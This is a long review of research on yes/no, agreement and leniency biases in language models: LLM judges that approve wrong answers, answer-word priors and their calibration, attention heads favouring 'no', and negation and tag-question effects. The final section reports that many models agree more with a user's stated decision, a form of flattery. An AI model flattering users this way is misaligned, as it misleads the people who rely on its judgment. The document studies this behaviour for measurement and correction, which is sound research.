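These results don't include accuracy on false items because the surgeons' votes are opinions, not facts. The surgeons may also have considered the work of recording every detail while the models did not, and it is easier to agree that studies should report something when someone else has to do the reporting.

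### Models that approve wrong answers

Researchers and companies often use one language model to grade the output of another, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. If the judge accepts false statements too readily, it gives high grades to wrong answers.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) examines this "agreeableness bias" in judgments of feedback on 366 incorrect programs from high schools. Even state-of-the-art judges recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback, compared with more than 96% of the valid feedback.

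*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how such errors distort a score. Suppose that θ is the true share of correct answers, q₁ is the judge's accuracy on correct answers and q₀ is its accuracy on incorrect ones. Then:

expected score = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If q₁ is 0.96 and q₀ is 0.25, the expected score becomes 0.75 + 0.21θ. A system that is right 20% of the time would score about 79%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score about 92%. The judge would therefore shrink a 60-point difference in accuracy to about 13 points. It would also overrate any system whose true accuracy was below about 95%.

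A researcher can estimate q₁ and q₀ from a sample that people have also graded, and then solve the equation for θ. With such a lenient judge, however, an error of one percentage point in the score becomes an error of nearly five points in θ. *Beyond Consensus* describes a regression-based correction that uses a small set of human grades and reduces the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2%, about half the error of the best combination of judges.

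Simply adding more judges is less effective. *Beyond Consensus* reports that a "minority veto", where a few rejections overrule the other judges, does better than a majority vote, but it can't catch errors that nearly every judge misses.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) shows how often judges err together. On LLMBar, a benchmark for model judges, votes within juries made up of a single Qwen3 model had correlations between 0.944 and 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide barely more information than one independent vote. Juries of the stronger MiniMax models had correlations of about 0.7, at which five votes provide as much information as about 1.3 independent votes.

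Some model judges are stricter than people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Kundu and Barbosa in which models gave essays lower scores than people did, and another by Mathew and colleagues in which models penalised minor errors that people discounted. One possible reason models are stricter with essays than with feedback on programs is that minor errors in an essay are often visible on the page, whereas invalid feedback on a program can sound sensible until someone checks the code.

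### False but plausible

More generally, models may accept false statements because the statements sound true. Most published text asserts things, and people rarely write a plausible falsehood to label it false. A model that learns from this text may therefore treat a statement's resemblance to what people write as evidence that it is true.

İyigün and colleagues suggest that models will endorse almost any clinically plausible proposal because they were trained on many published recommendations. Dentella and colleagues make a similar suggestion about grammar, since training text surely contains far more correct than incorrect English, but they call it speculation.

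The false items in these studies are plausible. A researcher who publishes a hypothesis has usually argued for it at length, and someone who writes a fake hotel review wants readers to believe it. Test writers also tend to avoid absurd statements, which make a test too easy. A model that judges by plausibility will accept many of these items even if it has no preference for the word "true".

Accepting a published hypothesis as true can also be reasonable if journals mostly publish hypotheses that the data supported, but a guess of "true" is useless to someone looking for the exceptions.

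However, plausibility in the training text can't be the whole explanation. PaLM and Flan-PaLM had the same pre-training, but PaLM judged about 49% of the false statements correctly and Flan-PaLM judged 81% correctly. GPT-3.5 tended to answer "false" on the same stories for which LaMDA always answered "true". Later training and other differences between models can strengthen, weaken or outweigh whatever models learn from the prevalence of assertions.

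To tell whether a model prefers the word "true" or relies on plausibility, a test needs statements that sound wrong, some true and some false. A model that prefers the word "true" should accept too many of the false ones, while a model that relies on plausibility should reject both kinds and so make errors on the true ones.

Reversing a hypothesis is an easy way to create implausible statements. Suppose a study finds that emotional advertising has no effect on purchase intent. Then "Emotional advertising increases purchase intent" and "Emotional advertising decreases purchase intent" are both false, but the first sounds more likely. A model with a strong preference for "true" would accept both, while a model that judged by plausibility would accept only the first. Cicek and colleagues asked about each hypothesis in only one direction, so their results fit either explanation.

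Dentella and colleagues included some correct sentences that look wrong because they have clauses nested inside other clauses, as in "The game that the child who the lawnmower had startled in the yard...". Despite their strong yes-bias, the models accepted these sentences only about half the time. If they had favored "yes" regardless of content, they would have accepted nearly all of them. Their answers therefore seem to have depended on both a bias toward "yes" and how normal a sentence looked.

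LaMDA's answers are the clearest evidence against plausibility as the explanation. Half of the statements were false according to a story in the prompt, and LaMDA didn't answer "false" to any of them. It must have had an overriding bias toward either the word "true" or the verdict it expresses, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Street and colleagues also recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" but left them out of the analysis because neither is a valid answer to a true/false question.

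Changing the answer words can help separate a preference for a particular word from other causes. Barkett and colleagues' neutral prompt asked whether the writer was "lying or telling the truth", while the other two used "deceptive" and "truthful". GPT-4.1 judged the writer truthful at least 85% of the time with every prompt, so a preference for one particular word is an unlikely cause. But all three prompts mentioned the truthful option last, so a preference for the last option could have contributed. The reviews also don't vary systematically in plausibility, so the results can't be used to distinguish a readiness to believe plausible text from a general preference for judging writers truthful.

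İyigün and colleagues had the models rate 40 of the surgical items again, this time with a single digit. The share of top-two ratings fell from 95% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 85% to 70% for Gemini, but only from 75% to 72.5% for Claude. Because the items were the same, plausibility alone can't explain the drops, so part of the lean toward high ratings in GPT-5.2 and Gemini depended on how they had to answer. The new prompt also told the models not to decline to answer, which may explain some of the change.

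The same study offers slight evidence that GPT-5.2 may give favourable answers by default. To check whether the models had memorised the surgeons' votes, İyigün and colleagues asked them what percentage of the panel had endorsed various items, including two made-up ones. GPT-5.2 answered 92% for a made-up item, the same figure it gave for a real one. Testing more made-up items, some sensible and some absurd, would show whether any such default depends on plausibility.

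## The built-in preference for the word "yes" or "no"

A model's answer-word prior, its initial lean toward "yes" or "no", comes partly from training and partly from the prompt. The way a researcher counts the answers can also add to it.

### Where the preference comes from

Pre-training teaches a model to give common words a higher probability than rare ones. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect when GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and how often it chose a topic correlated with how common the topic's name was in Google's word counts (a correlation of 0.67). If "yes" is more common than "no" in the training text, a model could favor "yes" for the same reason, though this experiment tested topic names rather than yes/no answers.

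Many tests use a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples before the real question. The examples teach the format, but they also push the model toward particular answers. Zhao and colleagues showed a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and had it label a balanced set of other reviews. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the last example outweighed the three before it. Reordering four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

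An answer can also lose because its probability is spread over several spellings. Suppose a model gives 0.20 to "Yes" with a space in front, 0.18 to "Yes" without one, and 0.30 to "No". The most probable single token is "No", although "yes" has 0.38 in total. Hasan and colleagues credit Holtzman and colleagues with describing this kind of distortion in 2021. Bhatt and Ivanova's pooling deals with it by adding the probabilities of the variants before comparing the two words. If the variants of "yes" have log-probabilities a and b, then:

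score for "yes" = log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

Pooling leaves out wordings that nobody thought to include, such as "That's right". An example on Bhatt and Ivanova's poster suggests how much it can miss. For "Sally pays salary to Harry. Is Sally Harry's boss?", the pooled log-probabilities are −4.675 for "yes" and −5.179 for "no", or about 0.9% and 0.6%. The recorded answer is "yes", though more than 98% of the probability lies on other tokens.

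The prior matters most on close questions, where the content does little to favor either answer, as in the Snow White example. A bias score that counts answers therefore depends on both the strength of the prior and how often the evidence is too weak to overcome it. A model that gets better at the questions will look less biased even if its prior stays the same.

### Measuring the prior on an empty input

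Zhao and colleagues introduced the standard correction, contextual calibration. They replace the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and keep the rest of the prompt, including the solved examples. An unbiased model would give each answer the same probability. When the solved examples were one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 labelled "N/A" as "Positive" with a probability of 61.8%.

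The next step is to divide each answer's probability by its probability on the empty input. Suppose that GPT-3 gives a real review a 58% chance of being positive. The corrected scores are:

Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

The answer changes to "Negative". With two options, this is the same as raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. It adds no knowledge to the model, so in signal detection terms it moves the criterion without changing sensitivity. But a badly placed threshold can keep a model from using much of what it knows. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 would have been right 94% of the time with a threshold of 68%.

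In practice, the method averages the probabilities from three empty inputs. This correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy vary less between prompts. Its main advantage is that it needs no labelled questions. Its weakness is that it assumes an empty input is neutral. "N/A" can mean "not applicable", which a model might reasonably associate more with "no" than with "yes".

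### Sixteen models with no common lean

Bhatt and Ivanova ran the most direct test of the yes/no prior. They tested 16 open models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), with two base models and their instruction-tuned versions from each family. Both question sets were balanced. COMPS-YNQ has 2,100 questions about general knowledge, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" (yes) and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" (no). EWoK-YNQ has 2,056 questions that depend on a sentence of context, such as "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?"

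Models in the same family leaned the same way when given the same questions and prompt, but changing either could reverse the lean. With zero-shot prompts, all four families leaned toward "yes" on COMPS-YNQ, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "no" on EWoK-YNQ. Few-shot prompts, with one "yes" example and one "no" example, reversed MPT's slight yes-bias on COMPS-YNQ and Falcon's on EWoK-YNQ. They reduced the size of the bias in every family except MPT.

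So a model's "built-in" preference can change from test to test. Hasan and colleagues found that newer models also vary, with some strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". Only nine of their 29 models had a floor (the lower of the two accuracies) above the 50% expected from a coin flip.

Instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions on both question sets, with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. On a scale where 1 means always giving the same answer, their bias was lower by 0.156 (zero-shot) and 0.146 (few-shot) on COMPS-YNQ, and by 0.040 (zero-shot) and 0.166 (few-shot) on EWoK-YNQ. With only eight pairs of models, the 0.040 difference could easily be chance.

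Bhatt and Ivanova then compared two ways of removing the bias. The first, Generic, measures the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the only context is the marker that begins a text, and subtracts them from the scores on each question. The second, Specific, instead subtracts the average scores on other questions from the same set. The table shows how much of the original bias remained, with a minus sign where it reversed. The accuracy changes are relative, so a 13.1% drop would take an accuracy of 70% to about 61%.

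| Questions | Prompt | Bias left, Generic | Accuracy change, Generic | Bias left, Specific | Accuracy change, Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS-YNQ | Zero-shot | −51% | −13.1% | −2% | +1.4% |
| EWoK-YNQ | Zero-shot | −36% | −6.1% | +9% | +2.1% |
| COMPS-YNQ | Few-shot | +44% | +2.1% | +7% | +7.2% |
| EWoK-YNQ | Few-shot | −108% | −0.9% | −6% | +5.3% |

The Generic correction went too far in three of the four cases, and in one it replaced the bias with a slightly larger one in the opposite direction. This isn't very surprising, because at the start of a text the model predicts how a document begins, which isn't necessarily with a word that answers a question. Contextual calibration avoids this problem because it leaves the rest of the prompt in place.

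### The correction with numbers

The Specific correction starts by running the model on a calibration set, which here is 80% of the questions, and averaging the log-probabilities of each answer. The correction term is half the difference between the averages:

c = ½ × (mean log-probability of "yes" − mean log-probability of "no")

(This c is a different quantity from the criterion in signal detection.) Suppose the averages are −1.0 for "yes" and −1.8 for "no". Then c = ½ × 0.8 = 0.4. On a new question, the model gives −1.2 to "yes" and −1.5 to "no", so its uncorrected answer is "yes". Taking c away from "yes" and adding it to "no" gives:

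yes: −1.2 − 0.4 = −1.6

no: −1.5 + 0.4 = −1.1

The corrected answer is "no", because the model favored "yes" by only 0.3 on this question, compared with 0.8 on a typical question.

Bhatt and Ivanova's paper describes the signs in reverse, with c added to "yes" and subtracted from "no". That must be a mistake, because it would double the average gap from 0.8 to 1.6. Their poster describes subtracting each answer's own average from its score. In the example, this gives −0.2 for "yes" and +0.3 for "no", which is the same margin of 0.5 in favor of "no".

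The calibration set has to be balanced. If "yes" were the right answer to most of its questions, a model with no prior would still have a higher average for "yes" because it answered correctly, and the correction would wrongly lower its "yes" scores.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) extended the method to 12 newer models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, and to questions with three or four options. About 100 calibration questions were enough. The paper describes a moderate bias toward "no" across all the models on yes/no questions with a few-shot prompt.

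The results for the smaller Llama 3.1 models show how much a bad threshold can lower accuracy. ARITH contains sums, and bAbI tests understanding of very short stories. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the correction.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ARITH | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| bAbI | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| COMPS | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
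| EWoK | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

The tuned model leads by an average of about 12 percentage points before the correction and by 0.3 points after it. On these questions, instruction tuning seems to have given the model a better threshold but very little extra ability to tell "yes" from "no". This result comes from one pair of models and one kind of prompt, but comparing only their raw scores would have led to the wrong conclusion about what the base model knows.

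Contextual calibration also raised the base model's scores on all four sets, by 6.6 to 11.8 points, though on bAbI the gain was less than half that of the newer method. On four-option exam questions it lowered the base model's scores by 9.5 to 14 points, so an empty input can give a badly wrong estimate of the prior.

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction for the prior measured in one setting works in another, changing only the model, the question set or the prompt. A transfer succeeded if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22% of transfers between question sets succeeded, and about 10% of transfers between models or between prompts. The test is harsh, since keeping 80% of a tiny gain is partly luck. But transfers between models or prompts also increased the bias slightly on average, so each combination of model, question set and prompt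 needs its own calibration.

### Why models say "no"

A growing number of studies examine the lean toward "no", which Braun also found in survey-style questions. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, report that models judged both value statements and the sentiment of texts more negatively when they had to choose between two answers than when they could use a continuous scale.

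Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) asked in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* whether models say "no" when they don't know the answer. They first sorted questions by whether each of four models had the right answer, a wrong answer or no relevant knowledge. For questions already in yes/no form, they avoided the words "yes" and "no" at this stage by having the model choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions on which the model's choice stayed the same.

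They then asked each question in two formats, once for a "yes" or "no" and once as a choice between two written-out options with the same meanings. For each format they calculated the accuracy where "no" was right minus the accuracy where "yes" was right, and called this Δ. Their negative bias score compares the formats:

negative bias score = ½ × (Δ for yes/no − Δ for two options)

If a model scored 80% and 50% in the yes/no format (Δ = 0.30) and 68% and 62% in the other (Δ = 0.06), its negative bias score would be 0.12.

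The score was highest for questions the model knew nothing about, where it was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. The two-option format showed no consistent lean, which counts against explaining the score as a sensible policy of saying "no" when in doubt. Such a policy can make sense because most candidate answers are wrong, but it should have appeared in both formats.

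Letting the models reply "Unanswerable" gave more direct evidence. On questions outside its knowledge where "yes" was correct, Qwen2.5 7B switched to "Unanswerable" for 94% of those it had answered "no", but only 30% of those it had answered "yes". For GPT-4o, the figures were 62% and 34%. Many of the "no" answers apparently meant "I don't know". With this option, however, Qwen also abandoned 60% of its correct "no" answers to questions within its knowledge.

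Giving the models a text that contained the answer also reduced the negative bias, which fits the same explanation. Asking them to reason step by step did not reduce the bias and usually increased it. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplifies a bias already present in the model. None of their four models was built to reason at length before answering, so this result may not apply to models that are.

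The word "no" also seems to matter. For every model except Mistral, the lean toward "no" usually shrank when the same question offered "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" and the model could reply with a letter. If "Yes" always came first, as it does in their example, a preference for the first option would have had the same effect. Using letters also does not remove any verdict attachment, which is a preference for the affirmative verdict itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that several of the newest models have a large verdict attachment even though their answers look nearly unbiased.

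### Attention heads that favor "no"

In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for the preference inside the model. They turned ordinary questions into yes/no questions by proposing an answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for the questions where "no" was correct. Most models they tested were usually right when they said "yes", but they also said "no" to many questions where "yes" was correct.

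A language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads. As the model processes each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and passes along information from each in proportion to its weight. The prompt in these tests named both possible answers, so Yu and colleagues could compare the weight a head gave to "Yes" (w_yes) with the weight it gave to "No" (w_no). For each token after the instruction, they calculated:

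(w_yes + w_no) × log(w_no / w_yes)

The sum over those tokens is the head's negative attention score. With weights of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", a single token contributes 0.4 × log 3, or about +0.44. Swapping the weights gives −0.44. A head that puts almost no weight on either word scores close to zero, even if one weight is many times the other.

The total score over all heads was higher when a model was more confident in "no", with correlations between 0.36 and 0.63 in four models. Yu and colleagues also identified the 100 highest-scoring heads separately for general knowledge, mathematics and logic, and found that the lists overlapped by 74% to 80%. Such similar lists would be unlikely if the preference depended on the content of each question. However, their standard prompt puts "Yes" before "No", so a head that favors whichever option comes last would also get a high score.

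To test whether these heads help produce the bias, Yu and colleagues retrained them. They selected questions that a model could answer correctly in its own words but wrongly answered "no" when the right answer was proposed. Then they trained up to 30 of the worst heads, one at a time, to make "Yes" more likely. They undid any change that raised the attention score, and stopped once the total fell below the lowest value for questions that the model correctly answered "yes". Training randomly chosen heads worked less well, which is the best evidence that the selected heads contribute to the preference.

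On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the retraining had the intended effect. The share of right answers that Llama 3 8B accepted rose from 55.5% to 68.3%, and its overall accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.7%. For Mistral 7B, the share of right answers accepted rose from 41.6% to 59.4%, and overall accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.7%.

The results on school mathematics problems are much less convincing. Mistral's acceptance of right answers rose from 16.3% to 78.2%, but its accuracy stayed close to chance, moving only from 50.1% to 51.2%. The reported figures imply that it said "yes" to about 16% of all the questions before the retraining and about 77% afterwards, so a strong bias toward "no" became a strong bias toward "yes".

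Yu and colleagues count this as an improvement because the F1 score rose from 0.247 to 0.617. F1 combines the share of "yes" responses that are right with the share of correct proposed answers that the model accepts. But always answering "yes" would score about 0.67 on a balanced set, and all four retrained models scored between 0.617 and 0.672 on these problems. Mistral could solve only about 13% of the original problems when it had to supply the answer itself, so there was little knowledge for a better threshold to reveal.

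The experiments show where some of the preference operates but don't explain how training produced it. Yu and colleagues say the causes need more research. Song and colleagues report that a model's attention to "No" varies with the prompt. Giving models the option to answer "Unanswerable" lowered the attention score in Llama and Qwen but raised it in Mistral, the only model whose negative bias also increased.

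If models say "no" mainly when they lack knowledge, then applying the same correction to every answer can't fully remove the bias. Suppose a model leans toward "no" by 0.2 on familiar questions and by 1.0 on unfamiliar ones. If there are equally many of each, the average lean is 0.6. Adding 0.6 to every "yes" score would leave a lean of 0.4 toward "yes" on the familiar questions and 0.4 toward "no" on the unfamiliar ones, even though the overall counts of "yes" and "no" could look balanced.

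## How negation, agreement phrases and tag questions move the answer

The wording of a question can change how often a model answers "yes" even when the facts stay the same. The question may contain a negation ("Is it false that...?"), ask for agreement ("Do you agree that...?"), or be a tag question, which is a statement followed by a request to confirm it, such as "right?". Studies of these wordings are hard to interpret because a single change often does two things. For example, replacing "Is this clause valid or void?" with "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" hints at an opinion and also changes the possible answers from "valid" and "void" to "yes" and "no".

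### Poll questions that invite agreement

In an early test, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues took 176 two-option questions from American opinion polls and reworded each one to suggest the first option (*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, 2024). One question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offered "yes" and "no". Nine models, two versions of GPT-3.5 and seven from the Llama 2 family, answered each version 50 times.

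Tjuatja and colleagues tested models for five human response biases and concluded that models generally don't share them. No model matched the human pattern on all five. The results for acquiescence alone look closer to the human pattern. The first option became significantly more popular in six of the nine models, by between 1.9 and 18.5 percentage points, and less popular in one (Llama 2 13B, by 11.9 points). The other two showed no significant change.

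Some of these changes mean little, because the models also reacted to typos and scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore. Tjuatja and colleagues added these misspellings as a control. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first option 5.5 points more often after the rewording, but the misspellings lowered that share by 12 to 29 points. The results for the three largest models, with 70 billion parameters each, are more convincing. These models chose the first option 7.3, 11.1 and 18.5 points more often after the rewording, and none of the three kinds of misspelling had a significant effect on them.

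It's still unclear what those three models responded to, because the new version turned a choice into an assertion, added an appeal for agreement and made "yes" the text of option A, all at once. The suggested answer was option A in both versions, so a constant preference for the first position or the letter A can't explain the change in their answers.

### The "no" answers in Braun's study

Braun thought that "wouldn't you agree" was a poor test, since it isn't always clear what "yes" means in reply to a negative question. His own study used several phrases separately, on legal texts with known answers. Seven of the nine tasks were in English, one was in German and one in Polish. In one English task, the neutral question was "What type of sentence is this?", and the model had to answer "Definition" or "Other". The other four versions asked for "yes" or "no":

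- "Is the sentence defining a term?"
- "Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- "Don't you agree that the sentence is defining a term?"
- "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?"

Braun compared each model's "no" answers with how often it had chosen the second option in the neutral version. In English, "Do you agree" produced more "no" answers in all five models, by 29% to 187%. "Do you disagree" also produced more "no" answers in four of the five, although "no" now meant the opposite. Braun concluded that the models were biased toward the word "no" rather than toward agreeing or disagreeing. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

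This conclusion assumes that the neutral version was a fair baseline, but the correct answers in Braun's appendix suggest it wasn't. The first option was right for 1,679 of the 3,394 English items (49%), but most models chose it far more often. The table, calculated from Braun's counts, shows how often each model chose the first option in the neutral version and how often it said "yes" in the others.

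| | Neutral, first option | "Is it...?" | "Do you agree...?" | "Don't you agree...?" | "Do you disagree...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 57% |

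Three of the models chose the second option so rarely in the neutral version that almost any other question would have produced more "no" answers. Most of the new "no" answers were right. With the plain yes/no question, accuracy on the English items rose from 61% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 58% to 80% for Mistral, from 59% to 74% for Gemma 2 and from 68% to 81% for GPT-4o. Only Llama 3.3 70B got worse, falling from 84% to 82%.

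One possible explanation is that the models preferred whichever option came first, since the neutral version never reversed the order. But "yes" also came before "no" in the other versions, so the models would have to prefer the first option less strongly when choosing between "yes" and "no" than when choosing between the original labels. The labels themselves may matter more. In a task about whether clauses stop a party from soliciting the other side's customers, the neutral version and the plain yes/no version asked the same question and differed only in the permitted answers. All five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, though half contain no such restriction. When the same models had to answer "yes" or "no", they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Without a version that lists "Unrestricted" first, nobody can tell whether the models favored "Restricted" for the label itself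 or for its position.

Mistral, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o still answered "yes" too rarely to the plain question, about 37% of the time when 49% would have been right. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from one task, which asks whether a clause caps a party's liability. The right answer was "yes" for 623 of those clauses, but the models answered "yes" only 209 to 233 times. On the other six English tasks, "yes" was right for 1,056 items, and the models gave that answer 1,073, 1,054 and 1,035 times, respectively. The liability task counts a time limit on bringing claims as a cap. The prompt included this definition, but a model that relied on the ordinary meaning of "cap" would have answered "no" to the time-limit clauses even without a bias toward "no".

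The four yes/no versions provide a better comparison than the neutral one because they use the same two answers in the same order. Every model answered "yes" more often to "Do you agree" than to the plain question (by 4 points on average), and more often still to "Don't you agree" (by 10 points over the plain question). This looks like a mild form of acquiescence, which Braun reported not finding.

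The "disagree" version is harder to interpret. A model that answered "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" consistently would have two shares of "yes" that added up to 100%. They add up to 98% for GPT-4o, but to between 120% and 130% for the other four, which is a surplus of "yes". (Braun describes the "disagree" answers as inverted, but the appendix totals match the raw counts of "yes". If they were inverted, Gemma 2 would have been wrong about 96% of the clauses on soliciting customers, after getting 96% of them right with the plain question.)

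Some of these models seem to have misread the question, so the surplus of "yes" answers doesn't prove that they favor the word. When Braun asked Gemma 2 whether it disagreed that a sentence was defining a term, it answered "yes" for 76% of the real definitions and 36% of the other sentences. That pattern would make sense if the question had been "Do you agree". Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" for at least 98% of both kinds, so its answers barely depended on the content. Of the three, only GPT-4o handled the negation reasonably well, answering "yes" for 19% of the definitions and 61% of the other sentences.

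### When "yes" confirms a negative question

The best evidence on negation comes from questions that require very little reading. Hasan and colleagues wrote 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, they stated that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asked, "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The answer is "yes", because anything probable is possible. If the first sentence says only that Savir might come, the expected answer to "Is it true that it is probable...?" is "no", because it doesn't follow that he probably will.

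Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and set it to the lowest level in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so the results concern quick answers, which longer reasoning might well improve. The bias scores ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, which nearly always answered "yes", to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model.

The questions came in five forms, each with a negated version that reversed the expected answer. The table gives the average accuracy across all 29 models.

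| Affirmative form | Accuracy | Negated form | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that...?" | 71.0% | "Is it false that...?" | 58.4% |
| "Is it correct that...?" | 69.9% | "Is it incorrect that...?" | 56.0% |
| "Is it probable that...?" | 71.4% | "Is it not probable that...?" | 56.5% |
| "Is it valid to conclude that...?" | 67.6% | "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" | 48.8% |
| "Does it follow that...?" | 67.7% | "Does it not follow that...?" | 29.2% |

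To find out why the last form did so badly, Hasan and colleagues compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". The models' accuracy fell from 52.3% with the first pair to 33.6% with the second. Some of the strongest models had the largest drops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Gemma 4 12B from 77.6% to 13.7%.

Sonnet and Gemma scored lower on the negated questions than a program that always said "yes" would, which is very unlikely unless they distinguished valid inferences from invalid ones. Such a program would score about 27%, because 11 of the 15 question templates contain valid inferences, for which the expected answer to a negated question is "no". DeepSeek-R1 32B behaved almost exactly like this program, saying "yes" to 98.3% of the questions with either wording and scoring 26% on both.

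The models were probably answering a different question from the one that Hasan and colleagues scored. A lawyer who asks "Is it not correct that you signed the letter?" takes "yes" to mean that the witness signed it. In ordinary English, people often use a negative question like this to ask the listener to confirm the positive statement. Hasan and colleagues point out this reading, but they scored "yes" as confirming the negation.

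Gemma 4 12B's answers fit the ordinary reading closely. Judging from the reported figures, it said "yes" to "Is it not correct" and "Is it not valid" for about 92% of the valid inferences and 30% of the invalid ones, compared with 97% and 27% on affirmative questions. So it answered much as if asked "Is it correct that...?" Counting "yes" as confirmation of the positive statement would raise its score from 13.7% to 86.3%, and Sonnet's to 82.5%.

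A model that overlooked the word "not" would produce the same answers, and this experiment can't fully rule that out. The 56.5% for "Is it not probable that...?" is evidence against this, because overlooking "not" should have hurt that form just as badly. Either way, the 33.6% is not a measure of how badly models reason. The ambiguous form also affects the main results, because "Does it not follow that...?" was one of the five standard forms. The six models that varied most between forms all scored between 50% and 53% on the "follow" questions, which is roughly what a model would score if it gave the same answer to "Does it follow" and "Does it not follow".

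The answer key for the invalid inferences has a separate problem. If Savir might be at the party, the reader can't tell whether it is probable that he is there. The answer to "Is it true that it is probable?" is "no" only in the sense that the premise doesn't establish it, and in that sense the answer to "Is it false that it is probable?" is also "no". Hasan and colleagues expect "yes" to the second question, so a careful model that answers "no" to both loses points and appears to have a no-bias.

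Claude Opus 4.7 may be a case of this. It rejected 87% of the invalid inferences in affirmative questions but gave the expected "yes" to only 24.8% of the negated ones, and its overall bias was −0.25. "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" doesn't have this problem, because it is directly about the inference. Gemma 4 31B got every question in the "valid" and "invalid" forms right. This defense doesn't apply to the weak models. On affirmative questions alone, ten of the 29 models have a floor above 0.5 instead of nine, and the most biased models still come last.

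### "Right?" and "maybe?"

None of these questions gives the asker much of an opinion. A tag question does, and people often use one when they have nearly made up their minds. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested tags on 106 models with 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. Neither option was the right one. After "I'm deciding what to name my new cat", the model saw one of three endings:

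- neutral: "Is Willow the better choice?"
- confident: "Willow is the better choice, right?"
- tentative: "Willow is the better choice, maybe?"

The model could reply only "yes" or "no". Parikh also asked about the other option, Luna, in the same three ways and averaged the results, so that a liking for one name would cancel out. A constant preference for "yes" cancels too, because it raises the share of "yes" equally for all three endings. The effect of the confident tag is then a simple difference:

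tag effect = share of "yes" to "right?" − share of "yes" to the neutral question

The tentative tag drew more agreement than the confident one in 103 of the 106 models, by 27 points on average. Part of that difference may come from the sentence's meaning, since "Willow is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Willow might be better, and a model can agree with that about both names without contradicting itself. Parikh therefore repeated the test with "I should go with Willow, right?" and "I should go with Willow, maybe?", where this reading is less of a problem. The difference shrank to 21 points, but the tentative tag still drew more agreement in 103 models.

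The confident tag affected old and new models differently. Compared with the neutral question "Is Willow the better choice?", GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often when the user added "right?", while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Among Anthropic's models, the effect was +7 points for Claude 3 Haiku, −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −14 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In five of six model families, the effect went from zero or above in older models to below zero in newer ones; DeepSeek was the exception. Across the whole panel, 35 models agreed significantly less with the tag and eight agreed significantly more.

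The trend isn't smooth, and newer models are also more capable, so Parikh can't say whether the change comes from capability, training or something else. But the resistance doesn't seem to depend on the word "no". When Parikh repeated the test with A and B in place of "yes" and "no", alternating which letter meant which, 48 of the 49 models whose tag effect had been clearly negative stayed negative. The positive effects were less robust. Phi-4 fell from +24 to +6 and Qwen 2.5 72B fell from +16 to zero, so much of the older models' apparent agreement was a tendency to answer "yes" that the tag strengthened.

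Newer models still seem to flatter people in another of Parikh's tests. When the user said "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher on average than with the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with the tag question and rose by 48 points with the stated decision, although both indicate which answer the user wants.

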